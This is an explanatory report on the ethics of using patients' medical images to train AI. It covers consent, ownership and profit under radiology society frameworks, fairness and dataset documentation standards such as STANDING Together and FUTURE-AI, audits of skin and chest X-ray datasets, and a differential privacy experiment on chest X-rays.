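The American College of Radiology, the European Society of Radiology, the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine (SIIM) and three other societies wrote the 2019 statement. Its authors included patient advocates, lawyers and a philosopher. They took comments from patients, radiologists and regulators until April 2019, according to SIIM's *Major NA and European Radiology Organizations Publish Statement on Ethics of AI* (2019).

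Geis and colleagues call their statement "aspirational rather than prescriptive". They expected the technology and the law to change quickly, and they thought some of the ethical problems were too hard to settle. For those problems, they describe the issue and suggest what to consider, and they recommend a strategy only where the answer seems clear enough. They left the rules to future committees and regulators. They wanted those regulators to have real power because they suspected that the people best able to make money from data would be the least scrupulous, and they called self-governance by data owners "unwise".

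On consent and ownership, the statement mostly describes national law. In the United States and Canada, whoever takes the scan owns the record, and the patient has a right to see or copy it. For Europe, Geis and colleagues write that patients own their data under the GDPR and that reuse requires their explicit consent. Ismail and colleagues make the same mistake in their dental review. *AI in Cardiac Imaging*, a British paper on heart scans, correctly notes that consent is only one of several lawful bases.

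Elsewhere the statement asks for more than the law does. Geis and colleagues argue that patients have consented to the use of their data only if they knew its monetary value. Very few consent forms would pass this test. The University of Chicago's admission form, for example, said that research might have commercial value but gave no amount. An amount would also be hard to give, because a single X-ray is worth almost nothing on its own and nobody knows in advance what a company will pay for the whole archive. Telling patients that a company may profit is a more realistic requirement, and the Declaration of Taipei already includes it.

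Geis and colleagues also describe a patient who joins a research project, learns that it has become a commercial product and withdraws consent. The developer has already applied to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for clearance, and retraining the model without that patient's scans would mean applying again. Geis and colleagues suggest that organisations be more open from the start about the possibility of a product, which would prevent some of these withdrawals, but they do not decide what the developer should do when a patient does withdraw.

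They are much firmer about exclusive contracts, which they call unethical because they take useful data out of general use and concentrate power. This applies even when someone has put a lot of work into cleaning and labelling the data. They warn that companies sometimes approach a hospital's administrators or lung specialists instead of its radiologists. The radiologists find out later that the hospital has promised permanent or exclusive access. A hospital-wide policy on who may sign these contracts would help.

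The statement does not settle who should be paid. Geis and colleagues ask whether the scanner's owner might own the image while the radiologist owns the report, given that the two are worth far more together. The shorter published version, *Ethics of artificial intelligence in radiology* (2019), adds that, at a minimum, codes of practice should block financial gain from radiology data unless the use helps patients and the common good, a condition the maker of almost any diagnostic product could claim to meet.

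Geis and colleagues ask whether a chest X-ray model developed in Southern California could do harm during a SARS outbreak in rural Asia. They want developers to count a model's right and wrong answers separately for women, men and other groups, and to match test data to the place where doctors will use the model. Labels can also be wrong. A fracture of the scaphoid, a small wrist bone, may not show on the first X-ray, so a label based on a second X-ray two weeks later is better than one based on the first day's report. Having three radiologists label every image would improve accuracy but cost too much. Geis and colleagues therefore ask developers to weigh better labels against their cost and to disclose how they produced them. The statement sets no minimum standard, so a developer can answer all of its questions honestly and still use a poor dataset.

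### The Stanford argument

Larson and colleagues wanted to get past the dispute between people who think patients own medical data and people who think hospitals do. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Hospitals collect data to care for patients. Once they have provided the care, the data have served their first purpose.
2. After that, everyone should treat the data as a public good, for the benefit of future patients.
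3. Everyone who takes part in health care, including patients, has a moral duty to help improve it.
4. Nobody owns the data in the traditional sense, so neither patients nor hospitals may profit from them. Companies may profit from the tools they build, but not from the data themselves.
5. Everyone who receives the data takes on the hospital's duty to protect patients' privacy, and a duty to the public to make the data widely available.

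Under the Stanford framework, researchers can often use scans without asking patients again. Ridley's *New framework could support ethical data sharing for AI* lists four conditions: privacy is carefully protected, researchers use the data in aggregate, the institution oversees the use, and patients can learn how their data may be used, for instance when they consent to care or from a public website. Patients would not necessarily be able to opt out, according to RSNA's *Researchers Unveil Framework for Sharing Clinical Data in AI Era* (2020).

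The article's abstract is more cautious, dropping the need for consent only when obtaining it is "prohibitively costly or burdensome". The cost of asking patients should not matter if they have a duty to contribute and no right to refuse. Making consent depend on cost therefore implies that patients have some claim to be asked, and that a hospital that can reach them cheaply should ask.

### Whether patients' claims end when care does

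The claim that the data's first purpose is fulfilled once care is given is weaker than it looks, because a doctor may want to compare a new X-ray with one from eight years ago. In *Clinical Data Sharing for AI* (Borfitz, 2020), Megan Doerr, a scientist at the open-science organisation Sage Bionetworks, expected some hospitals to argue that records serve care for a patient's whole life, or longer because of what they reveal about relatives. Larson allows in reply that the first purpose might take another 20 years to fulfil, but in that case a hospital can't say when its archive becomes a public good.

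Doerr's better answer is that data can be copied, so the hospital can keep one copy for care while researchers use another. This makes the claim about the first purpose unnecessary, because a copy could be useful to researchers on the day of the scan.

Even after data has served its original purpose, others aren't necessarily free to use it. A patient who tells a doctor about a drug problem expects the doctor to keep quiet about it after the treatment ends. The RCR guidance quotes a practical reason for this from the General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors: patients may avoid care or hold back information if they aren't assured of confidentiality.

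Larson and colleagues reply that researchers look "through" the data at anatomy and disease, not "at" the individual. This is a fair description of training a model to detect collapsed lungs, which doesn't require anyone's name. But the reply holds only if nobody can recover the patient's identity. Geis and colleagues thought that an organisation with enough other data could probably re-identify almost any radiology examination. Doerr goes further, saying that scientists cannot promise anyone privacy and should admit it.

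Economists use "public good" for something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that nobody can be prevented from using. Scans meet only the first condition, because a hospital can restrict access to its archive. When Larson and colleagues apply the term to scans, they are therefore arguing for how hospitals should treat them. They do not want open downloads like those of the National Institutes of Health's chest X-rays. Borfitz explains that they chose the word "wide" over "public" because users should have to identify themselves and accept responsibility.

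### Whether patients owe their data to others

The duty to contribute comes from *An ethics framework for a learning health care system* (Faden and colleagues, 2013). Larson argues from fairness that because people have benefited from health systems' research for centuries, they should not withhold data that could help others. This argument has some force, since someone whose doctor correctly diagnoses pneumonia from an X-ray benefits from what radiologists learned from earlier patients.

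The objection from autonomy is that even if patients have a duty to share their data, others may not take it without asking. Many people think they ought to donate blood, but no hospital may take it without their consent. Defenders of the Stanford framework could answer that giving blood involves a needle and half an hour, while sharing an anonymous X-ray requires nothing of the patient. That is true of the physical burden, but a patient may also object to the purpose of the research or to the company using the image. The Declaration of Taipei lets patients act on such objections by making consent the rule.

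Faden and colleagues described the duty for a health care system that learns from its own patients, but Larson and colleagues extend it to data for outside AI developers. An American without insurance may never benefit from the resulting product. Doerr agrees that everyone has the duty, but finds it easier to see in countries where one public system pays for everyone's care, such as Canada and the United Kingdom.

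She also opposes letting individuals opt out, because this would make already biased data even more biased. Instead of individual consent, she wants patients to be notified and society to decide collectively, mainly through legislation. This seems a better basis for overriding individual choice than the Stanford argument alone, because a legislature has some authority to decide for patients and a hospital has very little. It would also fit Taipei's exception for democratic laws. Europe's new health data law takes a similar approach but keeps an opt-out, so European legislators evidently thought that allowing one was worth the extra bias.

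Elizabeth Krupinski of Emory University wrote an editorial to accompany the Stanford article. According to Ridley, she liked the framework and expected most people to accept it, but thought the hard part would be the minority who "disagree or simply ignore the ethical considerations". These two groups need different treatment, because a patient who disagrees may have a good reason, while a company that ignores the rules should face a penalty.

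### Who may profit

A hospital following the framework could charge a company only what it costs to extract the X-rays, and could not give one company exclusive access. The company could then sell the resulting tool at a profit. Larson told Wells, in *Public good*, that making data widely available also lowers their commercial value, because nobody gains an advantage from having them. That is probably true if most hospitals share, but a hospital that shares alone loses the income while the others go on selling.

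*Cybersecurity considerations for radiology departments involved with artificial intelligence* repeats Krupinski's observation that almost every health care institution has received a request to buy its data. Borfitz expected resistance from large American medical institutions that earn considerable revenue from selling data.

Preparing the data is also expensive. Imaging archives can run to petabytes (millions of gigabytes), and Doerr points out that someone has to pay for the computing and for making different hospitals' records compatible. If each developer did this work separately, their results might not be comparable, and if users had to pay for it, talented scientists with little money might be shut out. Larson replies that whoever benefits should pay, which could mean public funding or payment by companies that profit from their inventions. Covering these costs doesn't require hospitals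 to sell data at a profit.

The ban on profit would be hard to police. RSNA says hospitals may share data with companies that fund their research, as long as the money supports the research and does not pay for the data. A company that paid for a new laboratory and received 100,000 X-rays in the same month could describe its payment as research support. It would help to check whether the hospital offered the same X-rays on the same terms to companies that had not paid for a laboratory.

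The restrictions are also uneven, because patients get nothing and hospitals recover only their costs, while the company may charge whatever it can for the finished tool, including to the hospital that supplied the scans. Larson considers this reasonable because companies invest a lot in development. *The ethical adoption of artificial intelligence in radiology* (Mudgal and Das, 2019), by two doctors in England's National Health Service (NHS), calls for data to be "appropriately valued" and for deals with AI companies to be centralised. Geis and colleagues have a similar complaint about the NHS trust that gave DeepMind 1.6 million identifiable records free of charge. They quote a critic who thought the health service had failed to realise that its dataset was the most important asset.

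The Stanford framework would have allowed the records to be shared without charge, but not in identifiable form. Whether to charge for data is the clearest disagreement about money in the radiology literature. The British doctors have a good case for charging where a public health service would spend the proceeds on patients. The Stanford rule is more attractive for a private hospital, whose interest in the income could affect how carefully it protects privacy. Larson and colleagues apply the same rule to public and private institutions.

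Larson later called ownership "an imprecise concept" at a 2021 conference and preferred to speak of rights to control access and rights to a share of the profit, as Healthcare Innovation's *At RSNA 2021, a Focus on the Ethics of AI in Radiology* reports. The distinction also helps his critics, because even good reasons not to let patients sell their X-rays would not justify stopping them from refusing access. Geis and colleagues mention one reason against sales, that a patient might sell the same scan to several buyers and so contaminate the data used to test models.

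### Duties that travel with the data

The Stanford group's proposals for recipients are less controversial. Ridley reports that a company receiving scans would have to use them only for the agreed purposes, and could not pass them on without the hospital's permission or try to re-identify anyone. Where a hospital shares data widely, users would also have to answer its messages for as long as they kept a copy. If a name remained in the data, for example on a necklace visible in a CT scan, the recipient would have to tell the hospital and discard the data as directed.

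These duties would fill the gap that HIPAA leaves for de-identified data, but until legislators act, they exist only in contracts. The hospital would have to check that its partner was trustworthy and kept its word, and Larson also wants regulations with penalties. Doerr asks who would oversee the data's use once thousands of people had access, since at present a researcher's institution can be fined or sanctioned. She also wants patients to be compensated if someone misuses their data, since a penalty paid to the government would not help a patient whose diagnosis had become public.

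To limit the risk of re-identification, Larson says hospitals should check images more carefully the more widely they share them. He told Wells that for Stanford's own widely released datasets, three or more people often look at every image after software has removed the identifiers. A dataset of 100,000 X-rays would then need at least 300,000 checks.

Developers can also send their models to the data. Sage Bionetworks used this approach in a breast cancer screening competition because it had concluded that its hundreds of thousands of mammograms could not be de-identified. Competitors submitted models, and Sage ran them on the mammograms and returned the results, so nobody outside saw an image. Sage still had to do a great deal of manual work to make the datasets compatible. Larson and colleagues apply the same ethical rules to federated learning, in which a model trains at each hospital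 without the scans leaving. This is consistent, because keeping the scans on site protects privacy but doesn't settle whether the hospital may charge for access or promise it to one company.

### Britain: anonymous images, but consent for companies

The RCR guidance sorts images by how easily someone could identify the patient. If an image carries a name, or a hospital number together with the hospital's name, researchers need the patient's consent. If it carries only a code that the recipient cannot link to the patient, the hospital may share it under contract and strict controls. If it has no direct or indirect identifiers and there is no reasonable prospect of identifying the patient, the hospital may share it without conditions or consent. Research still needs an ethics committee's approval.

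The guidance illustrates this with a database of images and genetic data from five NHS organisations. The RCR expects an ethics committee to agree that the researchers don't need consent, provided they have removed all identifiers. When a drug company asks for CT scans to study how a medicine affects body fat, the committee should still decide, but the RCR suggests asking each patient directly and explaining exactly which data the company will receive.

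The RCR recommended consent for commercial sharing because a national review had found that people worried about companies using their information for marketing or insurance. The recommendation applied "at present", until clearer rules arrived, and appears to cover even anonymous images. A university could therefore train a model on a hospital's old X-rays without the patients' consent, but a company should get their consent before training the same model.

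It is reasonable to care about who uses the data as well as whether the data identify anyone, but the two parts of the guidance are not very consistent. If a hospital may publish anonymous images without conditions, any company can download them. The recommendation on consent would then affect only companies that asked the hospital directly, which are probably the more responsible ones.

The RCR is unusually specific about accountability. Each NHS trust has a senior person responsible for confidentiality, but any radiologist who uses images for research is personally responsible for making sure identifiers have been removed. The guidance also says departments should tell patients about research, for instance with posters or a note in appointment letters. It dates from before the GDPR took effect in May 2018, so a hospital should check current law before relying on its categories.

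### Canada: broad consent and the hospital as proxy

The Canadian Association of Radiologists starts from a premise close to Stanford's. Its white paper describes a shift from a near-absolute right to privacy towards sharing anonymised data as one of a citizen's duties. But it still recommends that hospitals obtain consent, in revised forms such as broad consent, for using data in AI with appropriate safeguards.

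Asking patients for broad consent can go beyond what Canadian research policy requires. As Geis and colleagues explain, Canada's main research agencies require no consent for research that uses only non-identifiable information. Asking anyway would at least let patients learn about the research and refuse. But the association's position is less definite than the phrase "broad consent" suggests, because the white paper also mentions opt-out and "presumed" consent as alternatives. Under presumed consent, a patient might never hear of the project.

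Under the white paper, the custodian acts as proxy for patients who have not agreed to a specific project. The hospital should weigh the benefits to one group of patients against justice for all groups and the individual's privacy. This is a sensible role, but a hospital is a poor proxy if a company is paying it to approve the project. The Stanford ban on profit would make the Canadian arrangement more trustworthy, and Canadian hospitals could adopt the ban without accepting the rest of the Stanford argument.

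### Later guidance and the collection of training data

Some later guidance still deals with how researchers obtain data. *Ethical Data Collection for Medical Image Analysis* (Padmapriya and Parthasarathy, 2023) proposes a framework to guide data scientists, who usually work with scans that someone else collected, through possible ethical concerns before they analyse a dataset. This helps because a data scientist who downloads a public collection may be the first person in years to ask whether the patients consented. By then, however, the data scientist can refuse to use a badly collected dataset but cannot give its patients the choice they should have had. *Ethical considerations for artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2023), from the AI task force of the Society of Nuclear Medicine and Molecular Imaging, also covers data collection and names the privacy of the people in a dataset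 among four major ethical risks.

The larger radiology societies have since turned mainly to finished tools. In January 2024, five of them, from North America, Europe, Australia and New Zealand, published a joint statement, *Developing, purchasing, implementing and monitoring AI tools in radiology* (Brady, Allen and colleagues, 2024). Three of its authors also worked on the 2019 statement. RSNA describes the guidance as covering every stage from conception to long-term use, so training data fall within its scope. But RSNA's account focuses on what developers, regulators and buyers should consider before a tool enters practice, how to monitor its safety afterwards, and whether it could work without supervision. A hospital deciding whether to release its X-rays will probably find the 2019 statement more helpful.

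The *Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence*, by the American College of Radiology and SIIM, has an even narrower focus. The college's council approved it at the 2026 annual meeting, according to the American College of Radiology's *First Practice Parameter for Imaging AI*. SIIM called it an "operating manual" for deploying and governing AI in clinical work. It tells radiology departments to set up a governance group, keep an inventory of their AI models, test each model on local data and monitor its performance.

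One passage of the practice parameter covers data for building models. Departments should de-identify data to HIPAA's Safe Harbor standard "whenever feasible" before using it for fine-tuning (adapting an existing model to a new task or setting), local testing or retraining. If the data still contain protected health information, the department and the developer should first sign a business associate agreement that covers this use. The department should also check that its privacy notice to patients covers any new use of AI, and the college encourages openness with patients even when the law does not require it.

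The passage would apply if the hospital had bought a tool for detecting collapsed lungs and the manufacturer wanted some of the hospital's X-rays to retrain it. If the manufacturer meant to use identifiable scans to improve the product for all its customers, a business associate agreement might not be enough, because a business associate handles patient information on the hospital's behalf. A company that asked for 100,000 X-rays to train a new model would find nothing in the practice parameter on consent, payment or exclusive access.

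The practice parameter may still affect training data indirectly. Under it, departments should agree in advance on how well a model must perform, using measures suited to their own patients and to particular kinds of examination. A developer whose training data left out many such patients could lose a sale. According to The ICE Community, departments that follow good practice can already earn a designation from the college, and AuntMinnie reports that the council has backed the development of an accreditation programme. These incentives reward hospitals for choosing models that work, but they give developers no reason to ask patients' permission, since a model trained without it can perform just as well.

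## Fairness and documentation: STANDING Together and FUTURE-AI

The radiology societies want developers to test models on different groups of patients, but say little about how to describe a dataset or what to look for in one. WHO's equity principle is no more specific, and Article 10 of the EU's AI Act requires representative data without giving a method. Two voluntary international consensus projects give more detail. STANDING Together covers the datasets behind medical AI, and FUTURE-AI covers AI tools from design to daily use.

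### How gaps in a dataset harm patients

A model usually learns least about the kinds of patients least represented in its training data. *FUTURE-AI* (Lekadir, Osuala and colleagues, 2021) describes a model that outlines the heart on scans. Its training data were 52% male and 48% female, but 80% White. The model worked about equally well for both sexes, but its average accuracy was 93% for White people and 83% for Chinese people.

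They also cite a study in which models that look for abnormalities in chest X-rays missed disease most often in female patients under 20, Black patients and patients with basic health insurance. These errors are dangerous because patients whom a model wrongly labels healthy may wait longer for treatment.

Adding more patients from a group to a dataset does not always reduce bias against that group. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) describes an algorithm that used past health care costs to estimate how ill people were. The health system had historically given Black patients too few resources, so the algorithm underestimated how ill they were. According to Lekadir and colleagues, correcting this would have increased the percentage of Black patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. A larger dataset with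 the same cost figures would have led to the same error.

### The 2021 audit of skin images

Developers of skin cancer software rely heavily on public images, and a model trained only on images of light skin may not recognise a cancer on dark skin. Wen, Khan and colleagues (2021), in *Characteristics of publicly available skin cancer image datasets*, searched the medical literature and the web for public datasets that included skin cancers. They found 21 datasets, with a total of 106,950 images, that people could download freely or after a simple request. Two reviewers then examined the images and the accompanying information.

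The datasets included the patient's age and sex for about three-quarters of the images. They included skin type on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from I (lightest) to VI (darkest), for only 2,236 images (2.1%) and ethnicity for 1,415 (1.3%). According to MDedge, a medical news outlet, none of the images with ethnicity data were from people of African, Afro-Caribbean or South Asian background. Of the 14 datasets with a stated country of origin, 11 came only from Europe, North America and Oceania.

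Wen and colleagues concluded that the datasets substantially under-represented darker skin. Their figures do not show how many of the unlabelled images were of dark skin. But developers using those images would not know either, so they could not test whether a model worked equally well on all skin types.

### What audits have found since

*A Global Atlas of Digital Dermatology to Map Innovation and Disparities* (2026) used software to estimate missing skin types, ages and sexes in a collection of 1.1 million skin images. The estimates closely matched the labelled images. Types II and III were the most common, types V and VI were rare, and only about 3% of patients were under 18. The unlabelled images therefore probably do not contain many more dark-skinned patients, though software trained on few images of dark skin may be bad at recognising it.

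Other kinds of imaging have similar gaps. *Medical Imaging AI Competitions Lack Fairness* (2025) examined 458 tasks from competitions in which teams build models for a shared dataset. Organisers reported patients' sex for 29.9% of the tasks and their mean age for 18.3%. Where they reported sex, the average split was close to even, but some tasks had only men and others only women. A single-sex dataset makes sense for prostate scans but not for chest X-rays.

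For chest X-rays, *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found a clear male majority in CheXpert, and that most patients in another large dataset, PadChest, were over 65. It lists age and sex as unavailable for MIMIC-CXR. However, *Retrieval-Grounded Multi-View Reasoning for Clinically Reliable Radiology Report Generation* (2026) found them by linking the X-rays to MIMIC-IV, a separate dataset with details of the same patients. This gave age and sex for 94.6% of the 60,547 patients studied, and race or ethnicity for 79.0%. A team may therefore need to know about MIMIC-IV to check MIMIC-CXR for fairness. For IU X-ray, a collection of 7,470 images from Indiana, no breakdown by age, sex or ethnicity is public.

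### Datasets that lose information as people copy them

People often combine, filter and repost public datasets, and information can be lost each time. Wen and colleagues found that all 1,512 images from one 2018 skin competition task had reappeared in the 2019 competition. Another dataset contained the images of two earlier ones. A developer who trained a model on one of these overlapping datasets and tested it on another might unknowingly test it on its own training images, making the model look better than it was. Seven of the 21 open datasets they reviewed did not name their country of origin. The reviewers could not find one supposedly public dataset at its stated address.

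*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) describes similar problems with chest X-rays. The study used CheXpert data that already excluded 39,323 images with an uncertain label for at least one of five findings. Uncertain cases are often the hard ones, so a model tested without them may do worse in a hospital. VinDr-CXR, a Vietnamese dataset, listed one patient's age as 238 and came without patient identifiers, which makes it hard to check whether the same person appears in both the training and test images.

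These examples do not show how often copies lose information, but even one incomplete copy can weaken patients' protection. For example, someone who downloads a copy of MIMIC-CXR without its licence has not signed the agreement against re-identifying patients and may not know it exists.

### How STANDING Together reached its consensus

STANDING Together began in December 2021 with a review of existing standards and a survey. It then used a Delphi process, in which experts vote on proposals over several rounds and organisers revise the wording in response to comments. Alderman and colleagues report 194 participants from 25 countries in the first online round, 106 in the second and 71 in the third, which covered a single late proposal. *Data Fit for Health Equity*, a later summary, overstates the vote by describing four rounds of voting by over 350 people from 58 countries. Those totals also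 include people who advised the project or commented on it, and the 58 countries include those of people who looked at drafts on its website.

In June 2023, 26 people met in Birmingham, England, to finalize the STANDING Together recommendations. They included patients, clinicians, computer scientists, regulators and journal editors. Each recommendation needed at least 70% of the vote. The meeting removed three items and added one, leaving 29 recommendations, 18 for people who create datasets and 11 for people who use them.

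The online rounds had removed no proposals, because none reached the threshold of 75% of votes against. Alderman and colleagues acknowledge that tired participants may have accepted most items, and that working online and in English excluded some people. The Birmingham meeting was a tougher test but involved far fewer people.

### What the documentation must state

The 18 recommendations for creators cover roughly the following information.

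| Subject | What the documentation should state |
|---|---|
| Identity and access | A permanent identifier, release date, custodian, licence and permitted uses, with a summary in plain language |
| Purpose | Why the dataset exists, who created and funded it, their competing interests, and uses to avoid |
| Origin | Where the data came from, how the creators selected them, and what patients knew about their use |
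| Patients | Which groups are present or missing, and how staff recorded details such as ethnicity |
| Quality | Missing data, changes to the data, likely sources of bias, and how the creators produced the labels |
| Governance | Privacy laws, ethics approval, steps to protect identities, patients' involvement, and any earlier assessments of bias |

Creators should also state whether patients consented. If nobody asked them, or if no information is available, the documentation should disclose that. The source publication for ReXGradient-160K includes no statement about consent.

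People who use a dataset should decide in advance which groups a model might harm, and check whether the data represent the patients the model is meant for. They should then report the model's performance for those groups and look for unexpected differences in other groups. They should also disclose any use of attributes such as ethnicity, any adjustments made to narrow the gaps between groups, and any mismatch between the dataset's purpose and their own. If they find a risk, they should explain what it means for patients and how they plan to reduce it.

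### Three recommendations applied to scans

Under Recommendation 1.3c, creators should report how much information is missing, why, and whether some groups are affected more than others. In MIMIC-CXR, for instance, *Retrieval-Grounded Multi-View Reasoning for Clinically Reliable Radiology Report Generation* took ethnicity from the record of each patient's earliest hospital admission, but 12,692 patients had no admission record. Many of them may have gone home from the emergency department because they weren't ill enough to be admitted. A fairness test limited to patients with a known ethnicity might then provide little evidence of how the model performs on milder cases. If creators fill such gaps with estimates, they should also release the original data.

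Under Recommendation 1.3f, creators should explain who chose the labels, how the labels were produced and which ones are likely to be biased. Lekadir and colleagues cite a study of breast screening in which radiologists were less likely to detect cancers in patients with low incomes or from ethnic minorities. The reason is unclear, though part of it may be that these patients were younger and had denser breasts. A program that turned those radiologists' reports into labels would mark the missed cancers as healthy. A model could learn to repeat the error, and a test against the same labels would count its wrong answers as right. Labels based on later biopsies would reveal some of these mistakes.

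Under recommendation 2.2d, developers should report a model's performance, with its uncertainty, for each group they identified in advance. Suppose a model finds 360 of 400 collapsed lungs (90%) in one ethnic group and 8 of 10 (80%) in another. The 95% confidence interval is about 87% to 93% for the first group and 49% to 94% for the second, so the model might be equally good for both or dangerously bad for the second. The developer needs more scans from the second group before drawing a conclusion. Reporting only the overall figure of about 90% would have hidden this problem.

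### What the recommendations leave open

STANDING Together sets no minimum number of patients from any group. Its recommendations are meant to encourage thought, and Alderman and colleagues want teams to write a response to each one instead of ticking yes or no. They regard openness about a dataset's limitations as a strength, since no dataset is perfect.

This encourages creators to admit problems but makes enforcement harder. A company could accurately document that its skin images include almost no dark skin, report poor results for dark-skinned patients, and still try to sell the model. A regulator would then have to decide whether the risk was acceptable. Alderman and colleagues designed the recommendations partly to help regulators make such decisions, and let funders and regulators decide whether to make them compulsory. They also admit that small teams may struggle to find the time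 and money to follow them.

### FUTURE-AI: from imaging to all of health care

FUTURE-AI began in medical imaging, where five European research projects on imaging AI produced the 2021 version. It had 55 checklist points and six principles, whose initials spell FUTURE: fairness, universality (AI should work outside the place where it was developed), traceability (it should be documented and monitored), usability, robustness (it should cope with variation in its data) and explainability.

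Ten of the recommendations in FUTURE-AI (Lekadir et al., 2021) dealt with fairness. The paper advised developers to balance data as much as possible across sexes, ages, ethnicities and income groups, and to collect scans from several hospitals where possible. It also recommended that datasets include standardised information on patients' sex, ethnicity and location, subject to privacy law and informed consent.

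The current version comes from Lekadir, Frangi and colleagues (2025), in *FUTURE-AI*, published in the BMJ, a medical journal. It took eight rounds over two years. The group grew to 117 experts from 50 countries and widened the scope from imaging to all of health care. It kept the six principles, added a general category for matters such as privacy, and settled on 30 practices. Each has one rating for research and another for tools that doctors will use. These practices concern data most directly:

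| Practice | Research | Tools for clinical use |
|---|---|---|
| Define possible sources of bias early | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |
| Collect information on patients' attributes and on the data | Recommended | Recommended |
| Evaluate bias and correct it if needed | Recommended | Highly recommended |
| Test on data from outside the training set's source | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |
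| Provide documentation | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |
| Train with representative real-world data | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |
| Protect privacy and security | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |

The ratings are slightly inconsistent. Developers need to know patients' attributes to tell whether a dataset is representative or a model is biased, yet collecting them has the lower rating, even for clinical tools. Evaluating fairness has the higher rating but applies only "when possible", meaning when those attributes are available. A company could therefore choose not to collect them and then have a reason not to evaluate fairness.

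In the final vote, fewer than 5% of members disagreed with any recommendation. The group reached this agreement partly by dropping or softening contested ideas. It discarded recommendations that prescribed specific methods after experts objected to them, and it decided that requiring third-party clinical evaluations would be impractical at scale, especially where resources are limited. As a result, the 2025 guideline applies to more kinds of AI, but a radiology team looking for practical advice on fairness may find the 2021 version more useful.

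The change from "diverse, heterogeneous" to "representative" data also matters, because a representative dataset may have too few patients from a small group to test a model properly. If 1% of a hospital's patients belong to an ethnic group, a representative set of 100,000 X-rays has about 1,000 from that group, and perhaps a handful of those show a collapsed lung. Developers may need to include more patients from the group than its share of the population. The 2021 advice about balance supports this more clearly than the call for representative data does.

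### What CLAIM adds

The Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM) is for researchers writing up a study. According to *Current AI technologies in cancer diagnostics and treatment*, it promotes openness about study design, data handling, model development, evaluation and clinical deployment. A reader who knows how researchers selected their scans and tested their model can judge whether the results are likely to apply to another hospital.

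But Lekadir and colleagues say that CLAIM and several similar reporting checklists do not provide best practices for developing or deploying AI. A team could use a dataset that was 95% male, report every detail of it, and still meet the checklist's requirements. Those details would help a journal's reviewers object, but the team would already have trained the model.

CLAIM also applies to individual studies, but many teams may use the same dataset. If each team describes it separately, their accounts may differ, as happened with the age and sex data in MIMIC-CXR. STANDING Together puts the main description with the dataset, so later users can refer to it. Alderman and colleagues present their recommendations as a complement to reporting checklists.

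### When checking fairness makes patients easier to identify

The details that a fairness check needs, such as ethnicity, also make patients easier to identify, and the risk can grow quickly as details are combined. Suppose a dataset covers 40,000 people and gives their sex, exact age from 0 to 89 and one of six ethnic groups. That makes 1,080 possible combinations, averaging 37 people each. Adding the year of the X-ray, over ten years, reduces the average to about four. Many combinations would contain only one person, and patients from small ethnic groups, whom fairness checks are often meant to protect, would be the most exposed.

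A model may still use patients' ethnicity after it is removed from the dataset. Both consensus groups cite evidence that AI can infer a patient's race without being given it, and Lekadir and colleagues note that it can do this from chest X-rays, where human experts cannot. A model might use this information as a shortcut to a diagnosis. Deleting the ethnicity field would then protect patients' privacy but prevent researchers from discovering the shortcut.

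STANDING Together's recommendation 1.2c generally favours including relevant attributes, but says creators should publish only totals for each group if including them could identify or endanger people. Alderman and colleagues point out that revealing someone's sexual orientation could lead to imprisonment or execution in some countries. Publishing only totals is a sensible precaution, but it limits what developers can check. A developer who knows that 4% of patients are South Asian can see that the group is small, but cannot calculate how often the model misses disease in those patients without knowing which scans are theirs.

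FUTURE-AI (Lekadir et al., 2025) relies more on permission. It makes collecting personal attributes subject to informed consent and approval by ethics committees, which should weigh the benefits of preventing discrimination against the risk of re-identification. This works for new studies, but requiring consent for old X-rays can make the dataset less representative. FUTURE-AI does not explain how a committee should resolve this.

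Less precise data would often be enough. In the example above, replacing exact ages with ten-year bands would raise the average number of people per combination from about four to 37, even with the year of the X-ray included. A developer could still compare patients in their thirties with those in their seventies. The hospital could also keep the ethnicity data and run the company's model on its own scans, as Sage Bionetworks did with its mammograms, then report only the results for each group. The hospital would have to withhold or combine results for very small groups, since a result for one patient could reveal that patient's diagnosis.

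### An experiment with differential privacy

Differential privacy limits what a trained model can reveal about the people in its training data. It makes the result of training almost the same whether or not the data include any one record. Formally, for two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, a training method M must satisfy the following for every set S of possible results:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

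A smaller ε (epsilon) sets a stricter privacy limit, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for exceeding it. Developers cap how much each image can change the model at each training step, then add random noise. The noise makes it harder to detect individual patients, but also harder for the model to learn about disease. Earlier research found that this could increase discrimination, because a model already learns less about small groups.

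In *Private, fair and accurate*, Tayebi Arasteh, Ziller and colleagues (2024) compared models trained with and without differential privacy, using 193,311 chest X-rays from 45,016 patients, all labelled by radiologists. They trained the models to recognise eight findings, including fluid around the lungs and an enlarged heart, and tested them on 39,809 images from other patients. They measured accuracy by AUROC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random scan with the finding than to one without it, where guessing would score 50%.

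| Training | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Without differential privacy | 89.71% |
| With differential privacy, ε = 7.89 | 87.36% |
| With differential privacy, ε = 0.29 | 83.13% |

At ε = 7.89, AUROC fell by 1.55 percentage points for fluid around the right lung and by 3.82 for congestion. The drop was generally largest for findings that were already hard to recognise, and the number of examples made almost no difference.

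All the models did best on patients under 30 and slightly worse on those over 70. Stronger privacy increased the advantage for young patients, even though they were the smallest age group, but did not widen the disadvantage for older ones. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues suggest that X-rays of young people are easier to read because young people have fewer other illnesses and can cooperate better during the examination. The models were slightly more accurate for women than for men, with no clear trend as privacy increased.

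They also trained models to detect pancreatic cancer on 1,625 abdominal CT scans. At ε = 8, the private model was not significantly less accurate than the ordinary one. With much stronger privacy, at ε of about 1, the model performed noticeably worse for older patients. This dataset was far smaller than the chest X-ray dataset, and the researchers had no similar public scans to train the model on first. The chest X-ray results may therefore not apply to hospitals with small collections.

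The results are encouraging, but the formal privacy guarantee at ε = 7.89 is weak. Ignoring δ, it allows a result to be up to about 2,700 times as likely when a particular image is included as when it is left out. At ε = 0.29 the factor is only about 1.3, but that model lost more than six points of AUROC. These are worst-case limits, and real attacks may achieve much less. The guarantee for the chest X-rays also covers single images rather than patients, who had about four images each on average. For someone with four images, the factor at ε = 0.29 rises to about 3.2.

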